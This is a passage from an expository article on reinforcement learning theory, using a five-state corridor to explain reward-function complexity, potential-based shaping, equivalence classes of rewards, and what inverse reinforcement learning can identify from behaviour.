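# Counting the complexity of a reward function when many reward functions are equivalent

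## Why does the complexity of a goal depend on how its reward is written?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each move an agent can make, with higher numbers for better moves. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, the reward function serves as the goal. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers in several areas want to know how complicated such a goal is, mostly because they find simple goals more believable than convoluted ones. The natural way to measure this is to write the reward function in a fixed notation and see how long it is.

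Many different reward functions rank all possible behaviour in the same way, but some take far more room to write than others. If these functions express the same goal, one version of that goal may fit on a line while another fills a large table.

### A corridor with five states

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states and picks one of finitely many actions. The environment then moves it to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this last condition as a requirement on the states rather than an assumption about the world, so a state has to include whatever about the past still matters for the future.

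Take a corridor of five states, numbered 0 to 4, with the exit at 4. There are two actions, left and right, and both always work, except that left in state 0 runs into the wall and leaves the agent where it was. State 4 is absorbing, which means that an agent that enters it stays there and collects nothing more. The reward function R(s,a,s') gives a number to the move from state s by action a to state s'. Here it is 1 for entering state 4 and 0 for every other move. (Some writers let the reward depend on the state alone, or on the state and action. The three-part form is the one that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, adopt, and it leaves the most room for variation.)

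A policy π fixes what the agent does in each state, either outright or as a set of probabilities. To compare policies one needs a single score for each, and the standard score is a discounted sum. Pick a discount γ between 0 and 1 and let a reward that arrives after t further steps count for γᵗ of its face value. The return of a run is then

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward for the first move, R₁ for the second, and so on. The value function V_π(s) is the return that policy π can expect from state s, and averaging it over the possible starting states gives the policy's overall score, J(π). Sorting all policies by J produces the policy order. The optimal policies are the ones at the top.

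With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in state 0 and always goes right gets no reward for its first three moves and 1 for the fourth, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. An agent that takes one step back along the way needs six moves and gets 0.9⁵, about 0.590. An agent that never leaves state 0 gets nothing. Without the discount, the first two agents would both get 1, and the reward would not favour the faster one. Sutton and Barto include a maze with this fault as an exercise.

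### Why anyone counts

Length matters because of one way of deciding whether a system has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can ascribe mental states to a system as far as doing so helps us predict what it does, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) applies this view to utilities. Description length makes the idea measurable. An observer could describe a chess program by listing its reply to every position, or by writing "it plays to win" next to the rules of chess and a general recipe for finding good moves. If the second description is much shorter and yields the same moves, the observer has some grounds for saying that the program has the goal of winning. If the only reward function that fits is as long as the list, ascribing a goal doesn't shorten the description. Reward functions are often short enough to pass this test. Ng and Russell, in early work on inferring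 rewards from behaviour, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, also take it to be usually much more succinct than the policy. A sufficiently contorted reward function can account for almost any behaviour, so Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for policies that are optimal for simple rewards, and Vanessa Kosoy's measure of agency penalises complicated utility functions.

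### Description length and its constant

The most general notion of length is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), a survey by Grünwald and Vitányi, allows the program to be written in Fortran, Java, LISP or any other universal language (one in which a programmer could implement a universal Turing machine), and counts any input data as part of the length. K is small for a million zeros, because a short loop prints them, but almost certainly large for a million coin tosses, because no program does much better than quoting them in full. When x is the table of a reward function, K is small if a short rule generates the whole table.

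The definition leaves the language open, and up to a point this is harmless. Anyone with a short LISP program can run it in Python by putting a LISP interpreter, itself a Python program, in front of it. So K in Python exceeds K in LISP by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever x may be. The invariance theorem makes this general: for any two universal languages there is a constant c such that

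|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| < c for every x.

The constant depends on the two languages, not on x. It may be large, but it is irrelevant for long enough strings, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains.

The constant c, which limits how much the choice of language can change a string's complexity, can be arbitrarily large in practice. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) concludes that it then has a very great impact on short strings. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reproduces a passage in which Kolmogorov thought that reasonable languages would give estimates that "converge on hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". A few hundred bits hardly matter for a genome, but they exceed the full description of a corridor with five states.

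One could also design a language to make a chosen reward function simple. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a language in which that reward function and its planning method together have the code "0", while every alternative needs an enormous program. Such a language would be unreasonable, but they add that defining a reasonable one is a long-standing open problem. Any judgement of simplicity therefore depends on a prior decision about which things should be easy to write.

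### One corridor, two rewards

The corridor's reward so far is sparse, meaning it is zero nearly everywhere. A sparse reward is easy to write but can be hard to learn from, because an agent that starts by trying random moves gets no signal until it reaches the exit by chance. Designers therefore often add hints along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

Extra rewards meant to guide an agent can backfire if they are chosen carelessly. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in 1998. The agent earned a bonus whenever it headed for the goal, and turning back cost it nothing. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

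Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move leaves the optimal policies unchanged, where Φ, the "potential", can be any function of the state. An agent gains no advantage by going round in circles, because it loses what it gained from moving to a higher potential when it comes back down.

A natural potential for the corridor is minus the distance to the exit, Φ(s) = −(4 − s). It runs from −4 in state 0 up to 0 in state 4. The move right from state 0 paid nothing before and now pays 0 + 0.9 × (−3) − (−4) = 1.3. Working through all the moves gives this:

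| State | Right, sparse | Right, shaped | Left, sparse | Left, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward looks very different from the sparse one. Walking into the wall in state 0 now gives a reward of 0.4 each time, because the agent leaves a potential of −4 and arrives at one discounted to −3.6. Starting in state 0, an agent that does this forever collects 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 + … = 4. An agent that moves back and forth between states 0 and 1 forever also collects 4, and one that walks straight to the exit collects 1.3 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.81 × 1.1 + 0.729 × 2.0 = 4.729. Under the sparse reward the same three agents collected 0, 0 and 0.729, so each has gained exactly 4. Klassen gives the general rule that shaping changes the value of every policy in state s by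 the same amount, −Φ(s). The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and going right is still the best action in every state before the exit.

### Counting both

K is a poor tool for comparing these two rewards, because no algorithm computes it for every string and the corridor is far too small for the additive constant to be negligible. We can instead use a cruder code that lists only the state–action pairs with non-zero reward. Moves in the corridor are deterministic, so the state and action fix the next state and an entry doesn't need to list it. Five states and two actions make ten pairs, so identifying a pair takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. We use another 8 bits for the reward's value, which allows 256 different numbers, such as every tenth from −12.8 to 12.7. Each entry therefore takes about 11.3 bits.

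The sparse reward has one entry and takes about 11 bits, while the shaped reward has eight and takes about 91. Marking the end of the list would add a few bits to each. Xu and Rivera similarly use sparsity as a proxy for simplicity, because they consider specifying rewards for a few transitions much simpler than specifying them for all.

Deciding that the extra 80 bits aren't part of the goal requires knowing how someone built the shaped reward. An observer who has only the right-hand numbers can't tell the goal from the hint, and would need some reason to subtract that particular potential. For someone who does know, Sutton and Barto give a reason to leave the bits out. They advise that a reward should convey what the designer wants achieved and not how to achieve it, since a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. The shaped reward contains something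 like a map to the exit, which is advice about how to reach it. The advice does no damage in this case, but encoding it still takes the extra bits.

The gap between the two rewards also depends on the choice of code. In a language with arithmetic, the shaping term can be written as 0.9t − s + 0.4, where s is the current state and t the next one. That is ten characters, or 50 bits in an alphabet of 32 symbols, plus another 5 for a plus sign to join it to the sparse reward. The gap therefore shrinks from about 80 bits to about 55. In a corridor of a thousand states, the formula becomes 0.9t − s + 99.9, which is only one character longer, while the list of entries takes around 40,000 bits. A language with a ready-made word for "shaped by distance to the exit" could reduce the extra length to almost nothing. But none of these languages makes the shaped reward shorter than the sparse one. A language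 that did would have to be closer to Armstrong and Mindermann's rigged example.

The choice of version matters when someone uses the count to decide whether an agent has a goal, by checking whether "it pursues R" is shorter than a list of the agent's behaviour. The five-state corridor is too short for a fair test, because the list takes only one bit for each of the four states before the exit, while even the sparse reward takes 11 bits. The sparse reward is shorter from 14 states on, and at a thousand states it takes 19 bits and the list 999. (These counts leave out the recipe that turns a reward into a policy, whose length doesn't grow with the corridor. They also assume that the list is written out in full, though a richer language could shorten it to "right everywhere".) At that length, an observer with the sparse version finds that "it pursues R" is about fifty times shorter than the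 list, and concludes that the agent's goal is to reach the exit. Another observer, whose shaped version is written in the same simple code, finds it about forty times *longer* than the list and concludes that the agent has no real goal. Both have counted correctly, yet they disagree about the same agent, using reward functions that put all policies in the same order.

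## Which changes to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged?

The sparse and shaped rewards for the corridor rank all policies in the same order because the extra terms cancel when summed over a run. One line of algebra proves this and also shows when the cancellation fails.

### Why shaping cancels

Suppose an agent visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to its first reward, γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) to its second, and so on. After discounting, the total extra return is

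(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. The potential is bounded because there are finitely many states, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, and the total is −Φ(s₀). Skalse and colleagues prove the rule this way.

Every run from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, whatever the agent does. Averaging over runs gives V′_π(s) = V_π(s) − Φ(s), and averaging over starting states gives J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(S₀)]. The policy has no influence on where the agent starts, so all policies shift by the same number and their order stays as it was. For the policy that always goes right, the corridor gives these values:

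| Starting state | Value, sparse | −Φ(s) | Value, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 4 | 4.729 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 3 | 3.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The argument holds for any transition probabilities. The differences in value between policies also stay the same, so a policy that is nearly optimal under one reward function is just as close to optimal under the other, as Klassen points out.

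The argument needs a discount below 1, because with γ = 1 the leftover term doesn't shrink. If an agent walks from state 0 to state 3 and then moves back and forth between states 2 and 3 forever, its shaped total keeps alternating between 2 and 3 instead of converging. For the undiscounted case, Klassen requires an absorbing state that the agent is certain to reach under every policy, and a potential of zero in that state. The corridor doesn't meet the first requirement, since an agent can walk into the wall forever.

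### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

A bonus of 0.1 for every move to the right does not have the same guarantee. In the corridor, going right is still the best action in every state before the exit. But if the exit is worth only 0.2 instead of 1, the agent does better by never leaving. An agent that walks out from state 0 collects 0.146 for the exit and 0.344 in bonuses, or 0.490 in all. An agent that steps back and forth between states 0 and 1 forever collects 0.1 on every second move, which comes to 0.1/(1 − 0.81) = 0.526.

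Suppose a designer chooses a bonus F(s,a,s′) before knowing the transition probabilities or the base reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that if no potential Φ gives F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then adding F changes the optimal policies for some choice of transition probabilities and base reward. The bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment with a particular reward, as the bonus of 0.1 was in the original corridor. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, also points out that the theorem assumes a free choice of transition probabilities.

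A short construction shows why, at least for a bonus F(s,s′) that depends only on the two states. Suppose state z is absorbing and every other state has a direct move to it. Let T(x) be the total bonus an agent collects by moving directly from x to z and staying there forever. From state s, the agent can go straight to z for a total bonus of T(s), or go to s′ first for a total bonus of F(s,s′) + γT(s′).

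Suppose these totals differ by some amount d. Then choose a base reward under which the route with the smaller bonus is better by d/2. Once the designer adds the bonus, that route is worse by d/2, and the optimal policy has flipped. So the bonus is safe only if the totals are equal for every pair of states, which means F(s,s′) = T(s) − γT(s′). Setting Φ = −T turns this into the shaping formula. (Moves that stay in place or start from z need a slightly different pair of routes, but the result is the same. A bonus that also depends on the action is easier to break, with two actions that lead to the same place and earn different bonuses.)

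Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop must add up to zero. With discounting, a loop can yield a positive total bonus, as the laps between states 0 and 1 do in the shaped corridor, but every other run from state 0 yields the same total.

### Scaling and constant shifts

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every return by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With c = 10, the values of going right become 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. A negative c would reverse the ranking.

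Scaling always leaves behaviour unchanged, even though it isn't shaping. This is consistent with the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, because the theorem concerns a bonus that the designer fixes in advance, while scaling by c adds (c − 1)R, a bonus that depends on R. *Inverse RL* lists scaling as a special case of shaping, but that can't be right in general, because shaping preserves the difference in return between two policies and scaling by 10 multiplies it by ten.

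A change that keeps the individual rewards in the same order can still change the optimal policy. Suppose state 0 had a second exit that gave an immediate reward of 0.7. The far exit is worth 0.729 from there, so the agent should walk to it. Taking the square root of every reward leaves the far exit's reward at 1 and its value from state 0 at 0.729, but raises the near exit's reward to 0.837, so the agent should take the near exit instead. Skalse and colleagues call such changes zero-preserving monotonic transformations and note that they don't preserve optimal policies in general.

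Adding the same constant to every reward looks like yet another kind of change, but with γ < 1 it is really shaping. A potential with the same value k in every state adds γk − k = −(1 − γ)k to each move. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to each move, and every infinite run gains 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. (At γ = 1 a constant potential adds nothing at all.)

Adding a constant to the reward for every move can change behaviour when an episode can end. An agent collects nothing after a terminal state, so the potential has to be zero there, a condition that Skalse and colleagues include in their definition. A constant potential meets this condition only if the constant is zero. In the corridor, if the agent receives an extra 1 per move until the episode ends, walking out from state 0 is worth 0.729 + 3.439 = 4.168, while never leaving is worth 10.

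How much damage the constant does depends on its size. An agent that reaches the exit on move T collects γᵀ⁻¹ for the exit and c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) in extras. With γ = 0.9 this adds up to

(1 − 9c)γᵀ⁻¹ + 10c.

The policies keep their original order for any c below 1/9, including negative values. They all tie at exactly 1/9, and the order reverses above that. A cost per step therefore doesn't change behaviour in this corridor, but it can when there is a second exit. At a cost of 1 per move, the near exit is worth −0.3 and the far one −2.71, so the agent should no longer walk to the far exit.

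### Moving reward between outcomes

The next change redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, so it matters most where there is chance. Suppose the last step of the corridor is slippery, so that going right in state 3 reaches the exit with probability 0.8 and leaves the agent in state 3 with probability 0.2. The sparse reward gives 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for a slip, which averages 0.8. A reward that gives 0 for reaching the exit and 4 for a slip also averages 0.8. Every policy has the same expected return under both, although someone reading the second reward could easily conclude that the designer wanted the agent to slip.

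S′-redistribution is any change that keeps the average reward for each state and action:

E[R₂(s,a,S′)] = E[R₁(s,a,S′)],

where S′ is the random next state. It does change what individual runs are worth, since a run with three slips now earns more than a run with none. Shaping and scaling are more orderly in this respect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that together they correspond exactly to affine changes of the return, meaning that one multiplies the return of every run by the same positive number and adds a constant for its starting state.

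Redistribution also allows any reward value for a move that can't happen. The original corridor has 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 combinations of state, action and next state, and only ten of them can occur. The other 40 entries can hold random digits to any number of decimal places. So if redistribution doesn't change the goal, even the one-line sparse reward is equivalent to reward functions that are arbitrarily long to write down.

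Unlike shaping, redistribution is only safe for one set of transition probabilities. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 8 for reaching the exit and −28 for a slip. With the original 0.8 chance of success, this averages 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 28 = 0.8, the same as the sparse reward. If the chance of success falls to 0.5, the average is −10, and the agent does best to stay away from the exit. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, a redistribution that was harmless under the old probabilities can produce any average reward under the new ones.

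The problem disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and action, because reward can then no longer be moved between next states. Shaping is still possible, but the added term becomes an average over next states, γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s).

### Exactly which rewards share a policy order

Shaping, positive scaling and redistribution each preserve the order in which a reward ranks policies. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in a fixed environment where the agent can reach every state, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use this theorem as the basis for measuring distances between rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) makes explicit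 that the shaping must use the environment's discount and the redistribution must use its transition probabilities.

The proof treats each policy as a point, given by its occupancy measure. This is a list of how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state, with a visit at time t counting as γᵗ. Multiplying each count by the average reward for that state and action and adding up the results gives the policy's score, J(π), so the score is a linear function of the occupancy measure.

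Skalse and Abate show that these points fill a solid region of a flat space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. If two linear functions rank all the points of a solid region the same way, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The positive multiple is the scaling. Once the scaling is undone, the two rewards can differ only in ways that shift every policy's value equally. Counting dimensions shows that potentials account for all such differences in the averages. Redistribution accounts for the remaining differences, which don't affect the averages.

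A designer would write down eight average rewards for the corridor, two for each of the four states before the exit. The designer can change the potential in each of those states, and the overall scale, without changing the policy order. Subtracting these five free choices from the eight rewards leaves only three numbers' worth of information in the policy order.

Two rewards can order policies the same way under all transition probabilities and still differ by more than shaping and scaling, as a counterexample from Skalse and Abate shows. Both of their rewards are zero except for one action in one state. For that action, the first reward is 1 if the agent stays where it is and 0.5 if it moves on, and the second is 0.5 if it stays and 1 if it moves on. Under any transition probabilities, both rewards give this action a positive average and everything else zero, so both rank policies by how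 much they use it. In each environment, one average is a multiple of the other, but the multiple depends on the transition probabilities. The difference between the two rewards isn't a shaping term, so by the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, adding it to some other reward can change which policies are optimal.

### When only the best policies matter

Someone who only ever intends to run an optimal policy can tolerate larger changes. An optimality-preserving transformation starts with a free choice of a new value ψ(s) for each state. The new reward must then satisfy

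E[R₂(s,a,S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. This makes ψ the optimal value function of the new reward, because the best actions attain ψ(s) and no action exceeds it. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only changes that keep the same set of optimal actions in every state.

The bonus of 0.1 for moving right is an example, provided the exit is worth 1. Here ψ is about 1.073, 1.081, 1.09 and 1.1 in states 0 to 3. Going right attains these values, and going left falls short by more than 0.1 in each state. The bonus therefore preserves the optimal policy, but it changes the policy order. Stepping back and forth between states 0 and 1 used to tie with standing at the wall, and now ranks higher.

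Bad actions can also become much worse. If we subtract 100 from the sparse reward whenever the agent moves left from state 1, going right everywhere is still optimal. But a policy that goes right except in state 1, where it tosses a coin to choose its direction, sees its value from state 0 fall from about 0.61 to about −75. A policy that never leaves state 0 has a value of 0 under both rewards, so it was worse than the coin-tossing policy before the change and is better after it.

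The classes fit inside one another. Each row of this table allows everything in the rows above it:

| Changes allowed | What they preserve | Example that first becomes possible here |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Gaps between policies, in every environment | Hints based on the distance to the exit |
| Shaping and redistribution | Gaps between policies, in one environment | 4 for a slip and 0 for reaching the exit |
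| Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling | Policy order, in one environment | 10 for the exit instead of 1 |
| All optimality-preserving transformations | Optimal actions, in one environment | A charge of 100 for moving left from state 1 |

Which row to use depends on what the reward is for. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, consider shaping and scaling safe to ignore in most applications. They would allow wider classes if the reward will only be used to find the best policy for one task. Skalse and colleagues give a reason for caution even then. In practice, a learning algorithm often stops at a suboptimal policy, and the optimal actions alone don't determine which of two suboptimal policies is better. The last row also seems too broad for comparing goals. An agent that would rather stand at the wall forever than risk a step back from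 state 1 doesn't obviously have the same goal as one that just wants to get out.

### Agents that plan differently

All of these results assume an agent that adds up its rewards over an infinite future and discounts them at the rate they assume. An agent that looks only one step ahead behaves differently under the sparse and shaped rewards, even though the two rewards order policies the same way. In state 0, the sparse reward is 0 for both left and right, so the agent is indifferent. The shaped reward is 1.3 for right and 0.4 for left, so the agent goes right, and it keeps going right until it reaches the exit.

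The difference comes from the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which vanishes only in the infinite sum. An agent that looks n steps ahead still has it in its total, where it works like a guess about how good things will be beyond the horizon. Ng, Harada and Russell chose some of their potentials in this spirit. Klassen describes a grid world of theirs in which each step cost 1 and each attempted move went the intended way with probability 0.8. They estimated the remaining cost as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential. (A perfect guess, with Φ equal to the optimal value function, lets an agent act optimally by looking one step ahead.)

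Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged even when the potential is a bad guess at the value of each state. Reversing the sign of the corridor's potential gives Φ(s) = 4 − s. In state 3, going right then gives a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, and going left gives 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. The one-step agent therefore walks back from state 3 to state 0 and stays there. An agent in state 0 has to look 17 steps ahead to prefer going to the exit under this reward, compared with four under the sparse reward and one under the original shaped reward. All three rewards belong to the same equivalence class, even under the narrowest definition in the table.

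Jenner and Gleave warn that agents learning by trial and error may also end up with different policies for two equivalent rewards, because shaping can make a good policy easier or harder to find. This is unsurprising, since designers add shaping to change how agents learn.

Shaping can change the behaviour of even an agent with an unlimited horizon if it uses a different discount factor from the agent's. If the shaping terms use 0.9 and the agent discounts by g, the terms no longer cancel completely, and each arrival in a state s leaves an extra reward of (0.9 − g)Φ(s). With the original potential, Φ(s) = −(4 − s), and a g above 0.9, this extra reward is positive and grows with the distance from the exit. At g = 0.92, walking out from state 0 gives a discounted return of 4.89, while standing at the wall gives 0.4/0.08 = 5, so the agent never leaves.

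Under the sparse reward, the same agent would walk straight out, and so would an agent with any other discount between 0 and 1. Skalse and Abate note that the discount doesn't affect which policies are optimal when only one transition carries a reward. But they also prove that if shaping doesn't change behaviour under one discount, a reward inferred from that behaviour may have the wrong optimal policies under any other discount, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

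They presume that the harm would be small if the two discounts were nearly equal, but leave the analysis to later work. The corridor example gives some reason to doubt this. Changing the discount from 0.9 to 0.92 was enough to reverse the agent's behaviour, and with a potential a hundred times as steep, a change to 0.9003 is enough. The class includes potentials of every steepness, so even a tiny error in the discount can change behaviour for some of its members. The sparse and shaped rewards count as the same goal for an agent that plans without a horizon at a discount of 0.9, but may not for an agent that plans differently.

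## How much of a reward function can behaviour reveal?

Someone who watches an agent sees its moves but not its rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the agent's reward function from its moves. To do this, the observer has to assume something about how the agent plans. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the observer looks for reward functions that would have led the planner to return the policy they saw.

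Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. An agent that goes right in every state of the corridor could be pursuing the sparse reward, the shaped reward, or the sparse reward with a bonus of 0.1 for every move right. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help to tell them apart, because a perfect planner would behave the same way under all three.

Skalse and colleagues use a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce, such as a policy or a set of answers to questions. Two reward functions are in the same class if f(R₁) = f(R₂). With unlimited data, an observer can find the right class but can't tell its members apart, so the reward function is fully identifiable only if every class has a single member.

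Let g be whatever the observer wants to work out from the reward, such as an optimal policy. This ambiguity doesn't matter if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. Further calculation can't remove the ambiguity, because anything the observer computes from the data is the same for every reward function with the same f.

### Watching a perfect planner

Suppose the agent plans perfectly and the observer learns which actions are optimal in every state. Skalse and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations, the widest class from the previous section. In the corridor, the observer therefore cannot detect the penalty of 100 for moving left from state 1, since an agent that never moves left never incurs it.

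The theorem assumes that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Without this assumption, the observer can't even rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because every action is optimal under that reward and the agent could still always go right. With the assumption, if the agent never goes left, then going left must be suboptimal.

An observer who sees only runs learns less than one who sees the whole policy. If the agent always starts in state 2 and walks straight to the exit, the observer never sees what it would do in states 0 and 1. The rewards there can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to turn back.

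### What mistakes give away

An agent that makes mistakes can be more informative, if it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. A common model is the Boltzmann-rational policy, which chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to

exp(β A(s,a)),

where A(s,a) is the advantage of the action: its value, assuming perfect play afterwards, minus the value of the best action. The number β controls the noise. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect planner. Physicists would call 1/β the temperature.

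With the sparse reward, going left lowers the return by 0.0729 in state 0 and by 0.19 in state 3. At β = 10, the agent goes right 67% of the time in state 0, 82% in state 1, 85% in state 2 and 87% in state 3. With the bonus of 0.1 for moving right, the figures are 75%, 76%, 76% and 77%. A perfect planner would behave identically under these two rewards, but an observer who counts the noisy agent's mistakes can tell them apart. The observer can also easily rule out the zero reward, because it would make the agent go right half the time.

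The shaped reward gives the same four percentages as the sparse one. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it cancels out of the advantages. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy with known β determines the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution. The same holds for the maximum-causal-entropy policy, which comes from an agent that values randomness for its own sake and accounts for its own future randomness when planning.

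For that second kind of agent there is an explicit formula, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive. Every reward that explains a policy π has the form

f(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S')],

where v can be any function of the state. The first term comes from the observed behaviour. The rest is shaping with potential −v, and v turns out to be the agent's own value function, which the behaviour leaves entirely open. Economists knew of this gap much earlier: *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar's work of 2002 alongside that of Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions.

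The corridor has eight average rewards before the exit. The noisy policy gives one probability for each of the four states, which leaves four unknowns. An observer can determine these only with an assumption that doesn't come from the agent's behaviour. For example, if moving left never earns anything, the potential has to be zero in state 0, then in state 1, and so on up the corridor, which fixes the reward.

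An observer who doesn't know β also can't determine the reward's scale. An exit worth 10 at β = 1 produces the same choices as an exit worth 1 at β = 10. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work on how people choose routes and activities, makes the same point about rescaling a reward and its noise together. Rewards that produce the same behaviour can then differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling, which are exactly the changes that preserve the policy order. So an observer who doesn't know how noisy the agent is, but can watch it for an unlimited time in one environment, learns how its reward ranks all policies and nothing more about the reward.

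### Asking for comparisons

Another way to learn a reward is to show a person two runs and ask which is better. Suppose the person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns. In the corridor, walking straight out from state 0 returns 0.729, and walking out with one step back returns 0.590. At β = 10 the person prefers the direct route 80% of the time. If the exit were worth 2, the figure would be 94%.

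A person who never makes mistakes would choose the direct route every time in both cases, so their answers would give only the order of the returns. Noisy answers can contain more information because the rate of mistakes also gives the size of the gap.

The advantage depends heavily on the form of the noise. If the person pressed the wrong button 20% of the time, they would also take the direct route 80% of the time, whatever the exit was worth. Skalse and colleagues warn that many kinds of noise lack the Boltzmann property, and that even with Boltzmann noise the observer must see each comparison many times to estimate the gap.

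Perfect answers can still reveal size if the choices involve chance. A person choosing between the run with one step back, for certain, and a lottery with an 81% chance of the direct run and a 19% chance of never leaving should be indifferent, since 0.81 × 0.729 = 0.590. This indifference gives the ratio between the two returns. Choices between such lotteries determine the returns up to scale and an added constant, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result on expected utility.

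Without lotteries, how much perfect answers reveal depends on the particular environment and rewards. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a single state with two actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 1 + γ. Taking the second action once gives the same discounted total as taking the first one twice, and this tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards. In another environment, where only one move is ever rewarded, the person's answers would fit any positive reward for that move. Knowing only the order of outcomes may not be enough to choose well. If three outcomes have rewards 1, 0.6 and 0, the middle one is better than a coin toss between the other two, but squaring all the rewards keeps the order and makes the coin toss better.

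The length and starting states of the runs also matter. If all runs are complete and start in state 0, shaping adds 4 to every return and no comparison changes. If some start in state 3, the person can compare runs with different starting states, and the sparse and shaped rewards rank some of these runs differently. Walking straight out is worth 1 from state 3 and 0.729 from state 0 under the sparse reward, but 2 from state 3 and 4.729 from state 0 under the shaped reward.

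Short fragments reveal even more, because the potential left over at the end of a fragment doesn't vanish. Suppose the person compares a single bump into the wall with making no move. Under the sparse reward, both are worth 0 and the person chooses each half the time. Under the shaped reward, the bump is worth 0.4, and at β = 10 the person prefers it 98% of the time. Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible move exactly.

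The table applies these theorems to the corridor, with β known unless stated otherwise. Each column shows whether the data can distinguish the sparse reward from another reward.

| Data | Shaped reward | Exit worth 10 | Bonus of 0.1 for moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All optimal actions | No | No | No |
| Noisy policy, β unknown | No | No | Yes |
| Noisy policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choices between lotteries over runs from state 0 | No | No | Yes |
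| Noisy comparisons of runs from state 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row distinguishes the sparse reward from the shaped one. That row requires a person who can judge a fragment by the reward earned within it and ignore where it leaves the agent. A person who prefers fragments that end nearer the exit is adding their own potential to the reward.

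### A small change in the environment

It may not matter which of the equivalent reward functions an observer picks if the environment never changes, but it does matter when someone uses that function to predict what the agent will do in a different environment. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy.

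A room with a sticky door is enough to show the problem. There are two states, inside and outside, and the agent stays outside once it gets there. Inside, it can wait or push the door. Pushing gets the agent outside with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it inside. Getting out gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

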